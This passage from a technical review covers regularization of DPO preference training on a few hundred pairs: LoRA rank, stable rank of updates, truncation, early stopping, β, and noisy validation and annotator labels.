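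| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | About 10,000 problems | 1 and up | Not stated | None |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | GPT-2, supervised | 283,011 examples | 4–16 | Not stated | No clear trend |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 20–40 answers per person | 1–128 | Not stated | Better up to 32, then level |
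| Rottman and colleagues | Three 1B–3B models, reinforcement | 300 steps | 4–128 | 1 | More divergence, similar accuracy |

These results do not establish a bias penalty at low rank or a variance penalty at high rank for a few hundred pairs. Low rank clearly causes bias on large supervised datasets, but 300 labels contain far too little information to use the full capacity of even a rank-1 adapter. The main evidence for a variance penalty is the drop at rank 64 in Blair and colleagues' sweep, where the step size also grew with the rank. The personal adapters had even less data and many more parameters, yet they showed almost no penalty.

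The linear approximation gives a reason to expect this. LoRA starts with roughly the same strong and weak directions among the pairs as full fine-tuning. With a fixed $\alpha$, gradient descent learns them at about the same speed at every rank, so rank changes neither the bias nor the variance by much while the update is small. Both change with how far training goes, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If a high-rank run on 300 pairs goes wrong, it makes sense to try a lower learning rate or earlier stopping before blaming the rank.

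A small experiment could test this directly by running DPO on 300 pairs with randomly assigned labels, at ranks 4 and 64, with $\alpha$ fixed and several seeds. Random labels contain no information about preferences, so a larger loss of accuracy on real preferences at rank 64 than at rank 4 would be a true variance penalty.

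## How many directions trained updates use

The LoRA rank limits how many directions an update can use, but training may use far fewer. A rank-128 adapter could put nearly all of its update into three directions, and so could full fine-tuning, which has no such limit. If preference training concentrates its updates in a few directions, removing the small ones might remove noise without losing much else. Trained updates do tend to have a few large directions, but in some experiments the small ones mattered a great deal.

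### Stable rank

Unlike rank, stable rank takes the sizes of the singular values into account:

$$\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The matrix in the two-pair example has singular values 4 and 0.2. Its rank is 2, but its stable rank is (16 + 0.04)/16, or 1.0025. If both singular values were 4, the stable rank would be 2.

The largest direction's share of the squared size is one divided by the stable rank. A stable rank of 3.6 therefore means that the largest direction holds 28%, but the rest can be spread over many directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.143 has a stable rank of 3.6, and the 127 small directions hold 72% of the squared size. Another common measure, entropy effective rank, divides the singular values by their sum and takes the exponential of their entropy. It is 121 for the same matrix.

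### Measurements on DPO adapters

In *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) ran DPO on 2,000 samples from HH-RLHF with a LoRA rank of 128. The trained adapters had an average stable rank of about 3.6, which hardly changed between models with 70 million and 1 billion weights. Basu compares this with a stable rank of 128 for a random adapter, but that baseline is too high for such small models. A product of two random matrices with rank 128 has a stable rank of about 40 at a width of 512 and about 70 at a width of 2,048. The trained adapters are still more than ten times as concentrated as these random products.

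This concentration also appears without preference training. Basu also trained adapters by ordinary language modeling on the chosen responses alone, and their stable rank was similarly low. Because that training used no rejected responses, a stable rank near 3.6 can't be a count of the things annotators cared about.

The top five directions from DPO and from language modeling overlapped three to five times as much as chance would predict. In a matrix 2,048 wide, chance is only 5/2048, or 0.24%, so the overlap is about 1%. Basu describes this as finding the same directions, but it is little evidence that DPO mostly learned the general style of the chosen responses. Stable rank also had almost no correlation with the margin on new pairs, although five adapters are too few to settle that. Basu saved no intermediate checkpoints, and the loss was still falling at the end, so longer training might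 have given a different number.

The optimizer and the LoRA constant $\alpha$ also affect these measurements. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares single training steps on GPT-2 Small at LoRA rank 128. Steps from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, had a low stable rank, while steps from Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each step, used many more directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), rank-768 adapters for the text encoder RoBERTa had an effective rank above 100 when $\alpha$ was twice the LoRA rank, but below 50 when $\alpha$ was 8. With full fine-tuning, the effective rank stayed above 400.

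It is also unclear whether a low stable rank is good. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks at ranks from 1 to the full width, tuning the learning rate for each (*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, NeurIPS 2025 workshop abstract). The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the allowed rank. Validation accuracy fell once stable rank passed a threshold that depended on the task and the model. They conclude that LoRA works well because it stays effectively low-rank.

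However, that threshold applies to the stable rank of the whole matrix, $W+\Delta W$, which can rise just because the update is large. Suppose $W$ has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, so its stable rank is 2. An update that adds only four new directions, each with singular value 5, raises it to 3. The drop in accuracy might therefore come from moving the weights too far. *PoLAR* (2025) treats low stable rank as a defect and reports competitive results from adapters that force the update to spread over more directions.

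### Sparse updates can have full rank

An update can also be small by leaving most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. DPO left 81.4% of the weights in Tulu 3 8B effectively unchanged, but the update matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so the update was sparse but not low-rank.

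Rounding can produce both results at once. In this example, storage loses every change smaller than 1.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The original update has rank 1. The stored update has a zero entry and rank 2, but its stable rank is 1.03. An update can therefore have nearly full rank even when a few directions account for most of it.

Real models lose small changes in much the same way. Most store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main influence on how many changes are recorded. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticize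 Mukherjee and colleagues' test for ignoring any change below 0.00001, whatever the weight's size. With a test suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

DPO updates are also not always sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about 7% of weights stayed the same when the training responses were unlike the model's own output. Even the sparse Tulu update changed about 1.5 billion weights, which would be 5 million per pair with 300 pairs. Retraining only the weights that a full DPO run had changed gave nearly the same model, but identifying those weights requires finishing the full run first.

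### Why the largest direction may not be the preference

In the linear approximation, the update to one weight matrix changes a pair's margin by

$$\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top G\,v_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the SVD of the update, and $G$ is the part of the pair's gradient feature that belongs to this matrix. A direction's effect on a pair thus depends on its singular value and on how strongly the pair responds to it.

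Suppose an update has a length direction with singular value 10 and an accuracy direction with singular value 1. Preferred responses in the training data are often longer, so a typical training pair has a component of 0.3 along the length direction and 1 along the accuracy direction. Its margin is 10 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 4. The update's stable rank is 1.01, and truncating it to one direction keeps three quarters of the margin. But on a new pair with the same accuracy component and responses of equal length, the full update gives a margin of 1 and the truncated one gives 0, because truncation kept only the preference for longer answers.

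The small directions could equally well fit wrong labels. Singular values can't distinguish these cases, so one has to remove the small directions and test the model.

### Cutting a finished update

Truncation works well for refusing harmful requests. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF. Keeping only the top six directions of each matrix's update brought the success rate of harmful requests to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

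Truncation did much worse on a broader set of tasks. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two rank-64 adapters on synthetic problems with checkable answers. One run favored problems with short, direct solutions, and the other, problems that take several steps. Zhang and colleagues then split each adapter into its top 16 directions and the remaining 48, and tested each part alone.

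| Run | Part of the update | Problems like the training data | Transfer problems | Trap problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None (untrained) | 14% | 6% | 29% |
| Direct | All | 23% | 5% | 50% |
| Direct | Top 16 | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| Direct | Other 48 | 14% | 6% | 29% |
| Multi-step | All | 23% | 2% | 50% |
| Multi-step | Top 16 | 4% | 16% | 45% |
| Multi-step | Other 48 | 15% | 6% | 28% |

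*Accuracy, averaged over two wordings of each problem. Trap problems are meant to expose shortcuts.*

On problems like the training data, the top 16 directions alone did worse than no training in both runs. The other 48 had almost no effect by themselves, yet removing them cut accuracy from 23% to 1% in the direct run. This is hard to reconcile with the linear approximation, in which part of an update has the same effect on the margins with or without the rest. Some of the drop may come from formatting errors, because the scoring counts only an exact answer after a fixed marker. Truncation helped in one case, raising the multi-step run's accuracy on transfer problems from 2% to 16%.

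These updates were also spread over more directions than one might expect from their largest singular values. In a DPO run on a model with half a billion weights, Zhang and colleagues found a median entropy effective rank of about 42 out of a possible 64.

They also truncated to the top 16 directions after every training step. On problems like the training data, accuracy reached 16% in the direct run and 20% in the multi-step run, compared with 28% and 33% without truncation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the truncation procedure itself could have held back training. It fills the dropped directions with zeros in both LoRA matrices, and a direction that is zero in both gets no gradient. Training only the other 48 directions gave exactly the untrained model's scores in both runs, so that adapter probably never moved away from zero. A comparison with ordinary rank-16 LoRA would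 have helped to rule out the same problem in the top-16 runs.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, one direction per matrix can be enough to retain the trained skill. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept only the top direction of each matrix's update and enlarged it to the size of the full update. The resulting models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. Updates from supervised fine-tuning needed many more directions.

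Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found some evidence that the other directions fit the training data too closely. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its top direction. Compared with normal training, this clearly lowered training reward but only slightly lowered test accuracy. However, when they truncated a finished 32-billion-weight model as Cai and colleagues did, its instruction-following score fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and its safety score from 86.6% to 82.2%.

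They conclude that the smaller directions maintain these abilities. But enlarging the top direction could also do damage. The full update has a stable rank of 3.6, so matching its Frobenius norm means multiplying the top direction by 1.9, which nearly doubles any side effect of that direction.

*Delta-CoMe* (2024) had already reported that low-rank compression of finished updates can significantly degrade aligned models. Its method stores the directions with small singular values at lower precision, which worked better than deleting them.

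The best evidence that small directions can be harmful comes from classification. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) studied shortcuts such as treating a comment as toxic because it mentions an identity group. They fully fine-tuned three models on four datasets and kept only the top 5% to 20% of each update's directions. This reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcuts by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Deleting the largest directions instead lowered accuracy much more. So these shortcuts, unlike the length effect in the example above, were not in the large directions.

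Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its starting point, which any form of shrinkage would also do. Their truncation was also mild, since keeping even 5% of the directions in a matrix 3,584 wide leaves about 180, compared with a stable rank of 3.6. LoRA at comparable ranks did not reduce the gap in the same way, so truncating after training and limiting the rank during training are not interchangeable.

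### Training 13 numbers

Instead of cutting a finished update, one can restrict training to a few directions from the start. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, do this with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the top two singular directions of the pretrained matrix $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which several weight matrices can share. With 13 numbers for the whole model, the update stays within 13 fixed directions in the space of all weights. This restricts the update as much as PCR with 13 components would, but the directions come from the pretrained weights and a random draw instead of the training data.

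Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. Part of the 15-point gain may depend on the test setup, since Morris and colleagues report 88.2% for the same model before training in another comparison. In that comparison, the average over six math tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained, so training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full training.

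Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. A preference for a different tone or length might also need only 13 trained numbers. With 300 pairs, that would be about 23 pairs per number, so variance should be low.

Bias is the greater risk, because 13 directions chosen without looking at the pairs may not include the preference. How much of it they include seems to depend on the model. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model reached 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of similar size reached 60%. The GSM8K runs also used 90,000 rewards (three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each), which is far more feedback than 300 labels.

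## Early stopping and other shrinkage in preference training

Training only a few numbers is risky when nobody knows which directions a preference needs. Shrinkage avoids having to choose directions, because it keeps all of them available and limits how far training moves along each. A developer can shrink a preference update by taking fewer steps, lowering the learning rate, raising β or, in principle, adding weight decay. Several studies have found that DPO makes a model worse if it moves the model too far, often within the first pass through the data. But nearly all of them used thousands of pairs or more, and much of the harm they found has little to do with noisy labels, the reason for shrinkage in regression.

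### What each control does

In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early works much like a ridge penalty, and the sum of the learning rates over the run determines the strength of this effect. The same sum is a useful measure under Adam because each step moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate should therefore have nearly the same effect as taking fewer steps.

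In *Less is More* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered most questions normally after two epochs of DPO on 6,000 pairs at β = 0.01, but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. Stopping after the first epoch prevented this, and so did lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$. If the rate is constant, its sum over all training steps is only 20% larger for two epochs at the lower rate than for one epoch at the higher rate.

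β has two effects that work against each other. It multiplies every gradient feature, so under plain gradient descent a smaller β makes the first step smaller. But pairs also keep their influence for longer. Once the log-probability gap has shifted by 50, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.007 at β = 0.1 but still 0.38 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore gives a larger update in the end, which is why people call it weaker regularization. Adam removes most of the first effect, since it divides each gradient by its usual size. In a very short run with Adam, β should make little difference.

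These two effects may explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang write that a smaller β weakens the preference signal and a larger one can make updates too aggressive. On their 283,011 examples, β = 0.2 did best by a modest margin. Yang and colleagues take the more common view that a smaller β forces the model to suppress rejected responses harder. They found that DPO generally disturbed the angles between different neurons' weight vectors more at lower β.

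Raising β can remove most of DPO's benefit. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, DPO's win rate fell on all three of their benchmarks for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's win rate was 7.5% before DPO, 10.8% after DPO at β = 0.1 and 8.0% at β = 0.3. Their own method, which only rotates and rescales the weights, reached 11.4%. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), on the same method, describes it as limiting the weights in addition to DPO's limit on output probabilities. Restricting the form of an update can evidently preserve more of the benefit than restricting its size.

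Weight decay has almost no effect in a short run. At each step, AdamW multiplies every trainable weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay setting. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) used a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of up to $10^{-5}$. At the highest rate, thirty steps shrink a weight by 0.003%, and halving the weight in that time would require a decay of about 2,300. In full fine-tuning, decay also pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the starting model, so it adds to the update. With LoRA, decay pulls the update itself towards zero, because the original matrix is frozen. The practical equivalent of ridge is a penalty on the distance from the starting weights.

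### How soon DPO runs get worse

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) established the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. At low β, most runs did best within the first 25% of the first epoch. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence from the reference model kept growing.

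A quarter of that epoch is about 180 steps of 128 pairs. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 steps, so the best models had trained for at most about 30 steps at the full rate.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning also describes the win rates:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $R$ measures the gain over the starting model, a model at $x$ times the best distance keeps a fraction $x(1-\log x)$ of the best possible gain. That is 85% at half the best distance, 61% at twice the best distance and nothing at 2.7 times. For a small update, $d$ is proportional to the update's size. An update that is too small by a factor of two thus loses much less than one that is too large by a factor of two, as in the regression examples, where stopping late cost more than stopping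 a little early.

Smaller models got worse sooner. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further from the reference model and declined almost immediately. Models trained with IPO, which has a finite target margin, stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO, and the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

Keeping the update small did not stop it from relying on superficial features. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the change in a response's log-probability on the response's length. Length explained more of the change in small models and in runs with a small KL budget. This fits the regression picture, in which training learns the strongest directions first, if length is one of them. (The fit is loose, because these runs stayed close to the reference model through a high β. In the linear approximation, a high β should bring in the weaker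 directions sooner.)

Later studies found the same rise and fall at different times. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO and most existing remedies for its decline peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. Shi and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R models on 62,600 pairs in batches of 32. With DPO and IPO, very large log-probability gaps could coincide with a lower win rate, especially after 1,000 steps, or about half an epoch.

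Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, saw a much later peak. When they trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

The best stopping point therefore ranged from a quarter of an epoch to several epochs. These studies differ in model, β, learning rate and training method, which all affect how far one epoch moves the model. A rule such as stopping after 30% of the data doesn't carry over to a run on 300 pairs.

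### Why the lowest validation loss can pick the wrong checkpoint

The obvious way to choose a stopping point is to hold out some pairs and keep the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss on them. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) does this with 1,000 pairs and three epochs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) does it too, and the checkpoint from the first epoch usually has the lowest loss.

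Barla and colleagues found that this rule does not pick the best checkpoint. In their runs, checkpoints with a higher validation loss had better win rates. Rafailov and colleagues had already found little or no relationship between DPO's loss and its win rate, and the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly predicted win rate no better. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

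One reason is overconfidence. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has a size of 0.85. Its loss is 0.61, the lowest possible at that accuracy. With further training it ranks 75% correctly, but the margins grow to 3. The loss rises to 0.80 because each wrongly ranked pair now adds much more to it, so a rule based on the loss would keep the earlier checkpoint even though the later one is better at telling good responses from bad ones.

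That stopping point also depends on β in a way that quality does not. A margin of 0.85 means a shift of 8.5 in the log-probability gap at β = 0.1, but 85 at β = 0.01. At the same accuracy, the rule would let a run with β = 0.01 move the model ten times as far by this measure as a run with β = 0.1.

The second, more serious reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, while a user sees whatever the model writes. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one annotator prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. A model that gives each of these two responses a probability of one half minimizes the loss, but so does a model that always writes the third response, which nobody has judged.

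*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows how training can reach such a solution, using a model that ignores word order and learns only how often to use each word. Suppose this model writes two-word answers from the words "yes", "no" and "thanks", all equally likely at first. It trains on one pair, in which "yes thanks" beats "no thanks". DPO raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. The score of "thanks" doesn't change because the word appears in both answers.

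| Shift in log-probability gap | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Probability of "yes thanks" | Probability of "yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 11% | 11% |
| 1.7 | 0.61 | 16% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.44 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.7% | 99% |

The probability of the preferred answer rises at first and then drops almost to zero, while the loss falls throughout. A held-out pair of "thanks yes" and "thanks no" would have exactly the same loss, so validation wouldn't reveal the problem. The label is correct and the margin in this model is exactly linear in the weights, so the damage comes only from moving the weights too far.

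Something similar happened to the Mistral model in *Less is More*. The log-probability of preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The gap between them grew by 3,000, which even at β = 0.01 gives a margin of 30 and a loss of practically zero. This was the run in which the model sometimes wrote chaotic tokens. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained at β = 0.05 ended some answers by counting up from 1 or repeating itself, until the researchers raised β to 0.2.

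A fall in the probability of preferred responses is not enough to show that a run has gone too far. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as that probability fell, and declined only past a certain point. Shi and colleagues propose two better warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

- The entropy of these ten tokens stops rising and begins to fall. Rising entropy means that the tokens of preferred responses are losing their lead, and a reversal suggests that other tokens have overtaken them.
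- The total probability of the ten tokens falls, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. It may then switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example.

Both signs take little compute to measure and require no judge. Shi and colleagues report that these signs reliably accompanied declining performance, though on datasets of more than 60,000 pairs.

Some teams choose their settings by testing the model's output instead. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) selects β and the learning rate by average scores on a separate set of benchmarks. Monitoring win rates during training is expensive but possible. Rafailov and colleagues measured them at several checkpoints, using 256 prompts, although Barla and colleagues call such monitoring impossible.

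### Over-training and over-optimization

More training can do harm in two ways, which need different remedies. Over-training means fitting the noise in a small sample, such as wrong labels. This is the variance in the regression theory, and it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Over-optimization means increasing the margin so far that it no longer tracks the quality of the model's outputs. Extra steps make this worse even if every pair is new and every label is right.

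Researchers disagree about which of these DPO suffers from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the training data and reserves "reward over-optimization" for methods that train against a learned reward model. Overfitting does not easily explain a decline in the first quarter of an epoch, when the model has not seen any pair twice and has had little chance to memorize wrong labels.

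Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also points to over-optimization. The same reward model labelled their summarization pairs and scored the results, so the decline can't be due to a difference between the preferences used for labelling and those used for scoring.

*GAW-PO* (2026) tested a range of β values and found that standard DPO, averaged over 11 benchmarks, did best at about β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. The paper attributes this to DPO also penalizing the good tokens in rejected responses, more strongly as β falls. With a method that weights tokens individually, performance kept improving as β decreased. If wrong labels had caused the decline, reweighting the tokens within each response would probably not have removed it.

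More data can make over-optimization worse, because a pass through more pairs takes more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate, after observing that performance rises to a task-dependent optimum and then falls with further training. The final runs made one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, so the size of the dataset determined when training stopped.

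Adding more preference pairs does not necessarily widen the range of responses they cover. Barla and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's need for data on every kind of response the model might come to write, including bad ones. In theory, enough such data would solve the problem, but no preference dataset comes close.

The clearest evidence of over-training comes from much smaller datasets. Li and colleagues fitted personal adapters to 20 to 40 survey answers per person. When they trained for 10 epochs instead of 5, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.9% on a survey about trust in science and from 65.4% to 64.3% on one about family and relationships. They attribute this to overfitting. Repeated runs on two other datasets had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the first drop is probably real and the second is less certain. Li and colleagues did not use DPO, which might overfit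 faster or more slowly. Still, doubling the length of training lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the exact stopping time doesn't seem to have been critical.

Two recent methods build a form of shrinkage into DPO itself. Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that DPO's loss contains a term that penalizes large shifts in the log-probability gap. This term acts like a KL penalty only if the current model wrote the responses. In ordinary DPO the responses are fixed, so the penalty loses its effect as the model moves away from them. Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

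$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. If the log-probability of both responses falls by 5, this weight is about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no further influence. In the summarization experiment at low β, training came to a halt by itself at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}\approx5.5$, without any validation data. That would be convenient with 300 pairs, although a pair can also lose its influence before the model has learned from it.

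Barla and colleagues split the pairs into two or three groups and train a separate LoRA adapter on each. When the model generates text, a response gets a high probability only if all the adapters favor it. If one adapter raises a response's log-probability by 3, another raises it by 2 and a third lowers it by 1, the method uses the lowest value, −1. This weakens whatever the groups disagree about, including the effect of wrong labels that appear in only one group. A spectral filter can't do this because it ignores the labels. The method's best win rate against the starting model was 76% for Llama and 87% for Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two other remedies. Using more groups than necessary hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each adapter then had less data. With 300 pairs, three groups would leave each adapter 100.

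### Stopping a run on 300 pairs

At a batch size of 32, one pass through 300 pairs takes ten steps. Shi and colleagues used the same batch size and checked for early stopping every 50 steps, which here would be once every five epochs. The warm-up matters at least as much as the stopping rule. The table gives the sum of the learning rates as an equivalent number of steps at the full rate, for a rate that rises linearly and then stays constant.

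| Length of warm-up | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 9 | 29 | 99 |
| 20 steps | 2.8 | 20.5 | 90.5 |
| 150 steps | 0.4 | 3.1 | 34 |

One epoch with a 3-step warm-up allows three times as much movement as three epochs with a 150-step warm-up. Rafailov and colleagues used 150 warm-up steps and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used 20, so copying the settings of a larger study could easily leave a model almost untrained. A developer might then see no improvement after three epochs and blame the data. Decaying the learning rate to zero over the run, as many recipes do, roughly halves the movement allowed after the warm-up.

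The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of when over-optimization could begin. The low-β runs of Rafailov and colleagues peaked within about 105 full-rate steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. With 300 pairs, the same rate and a 3-step warm-up, that much movement would take about 11 epochs. The model would by then have trained on every wrong label 11 times, so over-training might well come first. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used a learning rate 40 times as high. At that rate and with its 20-step warm-up, a single pass through 300 pairs would allow the same movement, so over-optimization could start before any pair was repeated. The comparison ignores differences between models and optimizers, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

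None of these studies varies β or weight decay for DPO on fewer than 1,000 pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* has the nearest thing to a stopping experiment at that size. It compares checkpoints in its sonnet runs, where DPO helped only slightly or not at all. *Towards Spec Learning* uses 1,000 pairs but only one recipe, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, LoRA at rank 32 and three epochs of 63 steps. It chooses its checkpoint by validation loss, which Barla and colleagues found unreliable on a much larger dataset. With a few hundred pairs, the held-out set would also be so small that chance could decide which checkpoint has the lowest loss.

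## Choosing a rank, penalty or stopping time from a few hundred pairs

The theorems that favor truncation compare methods at their best settings, which nobody knows in advance. Developers usually choose settings by training with several and scoring each on held-out pairs. With only a few hundred pairs, those scores are so noisy that the best score may be mostly luck.

### The noise in a validation score

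A team with 400 pairs might train on 300 and hold out 100. If a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly in the long run, its score on 100 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. Neighboring settings usually differ by much less. In Blair and colleagues' rank sweep, for example, ranks 8 and 16 were 0.4 points apart. To detect a gap of 2 points at two standard errors, with separate held-out pairs for each setting, one would need 4,200 pairs per setting.

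Trying more settings makes the best score less trustworthy. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on its own 100 held-out pairs, the highest score will average about 77%.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed published tuning runs, mostly on tabular data. They excluded runs in which tuning hardly improved on the initial setting. In about 10% of the rest, the setting with the best validation score did worse on new data than the initial one.

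Some of these runs held out a fifth of 500 examples, which again gives 100 held-out examples. According to the model fitted by Schneider and colleagues, after a search over 500 settings, the selected penalized linear model is about 1.1 points less accurate than the best one tried, and the selected neural network is about 2.3 points less accurate. These differences are modest, although preference labels may well be noisier than the labels in those datasets.

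### Cross-validation and paired comparison

Five-fold cross-validation splits 400 pairs into five groups of 80, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, and repeats this so that each group is the test set once. All 400 pairs then contribute to the score, which cuts the standard error to about 2.3 points. This figure is approximate because the five models share most of their training data, and no unbiased estimate of the variance exists. Pairs from the same prompt should stay in the same group so that no model is tested on prompts it was trained on.

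Repeating the procedure with new random splits averages out the variation caused by the split. For the linear model above, five repeats of five-fold cross-validation reduce the loss from 1.1 points to about 0.35. Repetition does not remove the variation caused by which 400 pairs the team happened to collect.

Comparing settings on the same pairs also helps, because pairs that two settings rank alike cancel out. If the settings disagree on a fraction $d$ of $n$ pairs and are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10% disagreement on 400 pairs, this is 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 if each setting had its own 400 pairs. A one-point gap is still too small to detect, so it makes sense to try a few widely spaced settings instead of a fine grid. When two settings tie, the smaller update is usually safer, since stopping much too late tends to do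 more harm than stopping a little early.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies cross-validation to 291 preference pairs. Each pair contains two chatbot answers to a user's question, one written with access to notes about that user and one without. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty predicts the user's choice from about 12 features, such as the relative length of the answers. An outer loop tests on one fifth of the users at a time, and an inner loop chooses among five penalties using only the other users. A language model proposed the features from labeled examples, so the researchers repeated that step in every outer fold to keep the test labels from influencing the choice of features.

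The regression predicted 72.8% of choices, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Always picking the answer without notes would have been right 55.0% of the time. The five penalties were far apart. Under the usual definition of the setting, the strongest keeps about 15% of a typical direction and the weakest about 95%.

### How much annotators disagree

The best penalty and number of components depend on how noisy the labels are. Some of the noise arises because people sometimes answer the same comparison differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten users repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

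If each choice is an independent, noisy reading of a stable preference, 68% agreement means that 20% of choices are wrong. The error rate is 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because a switch to "about the same" counts as disagreement. Hiring more careful annotators might not help much, since the users were judging answers to their own questions.

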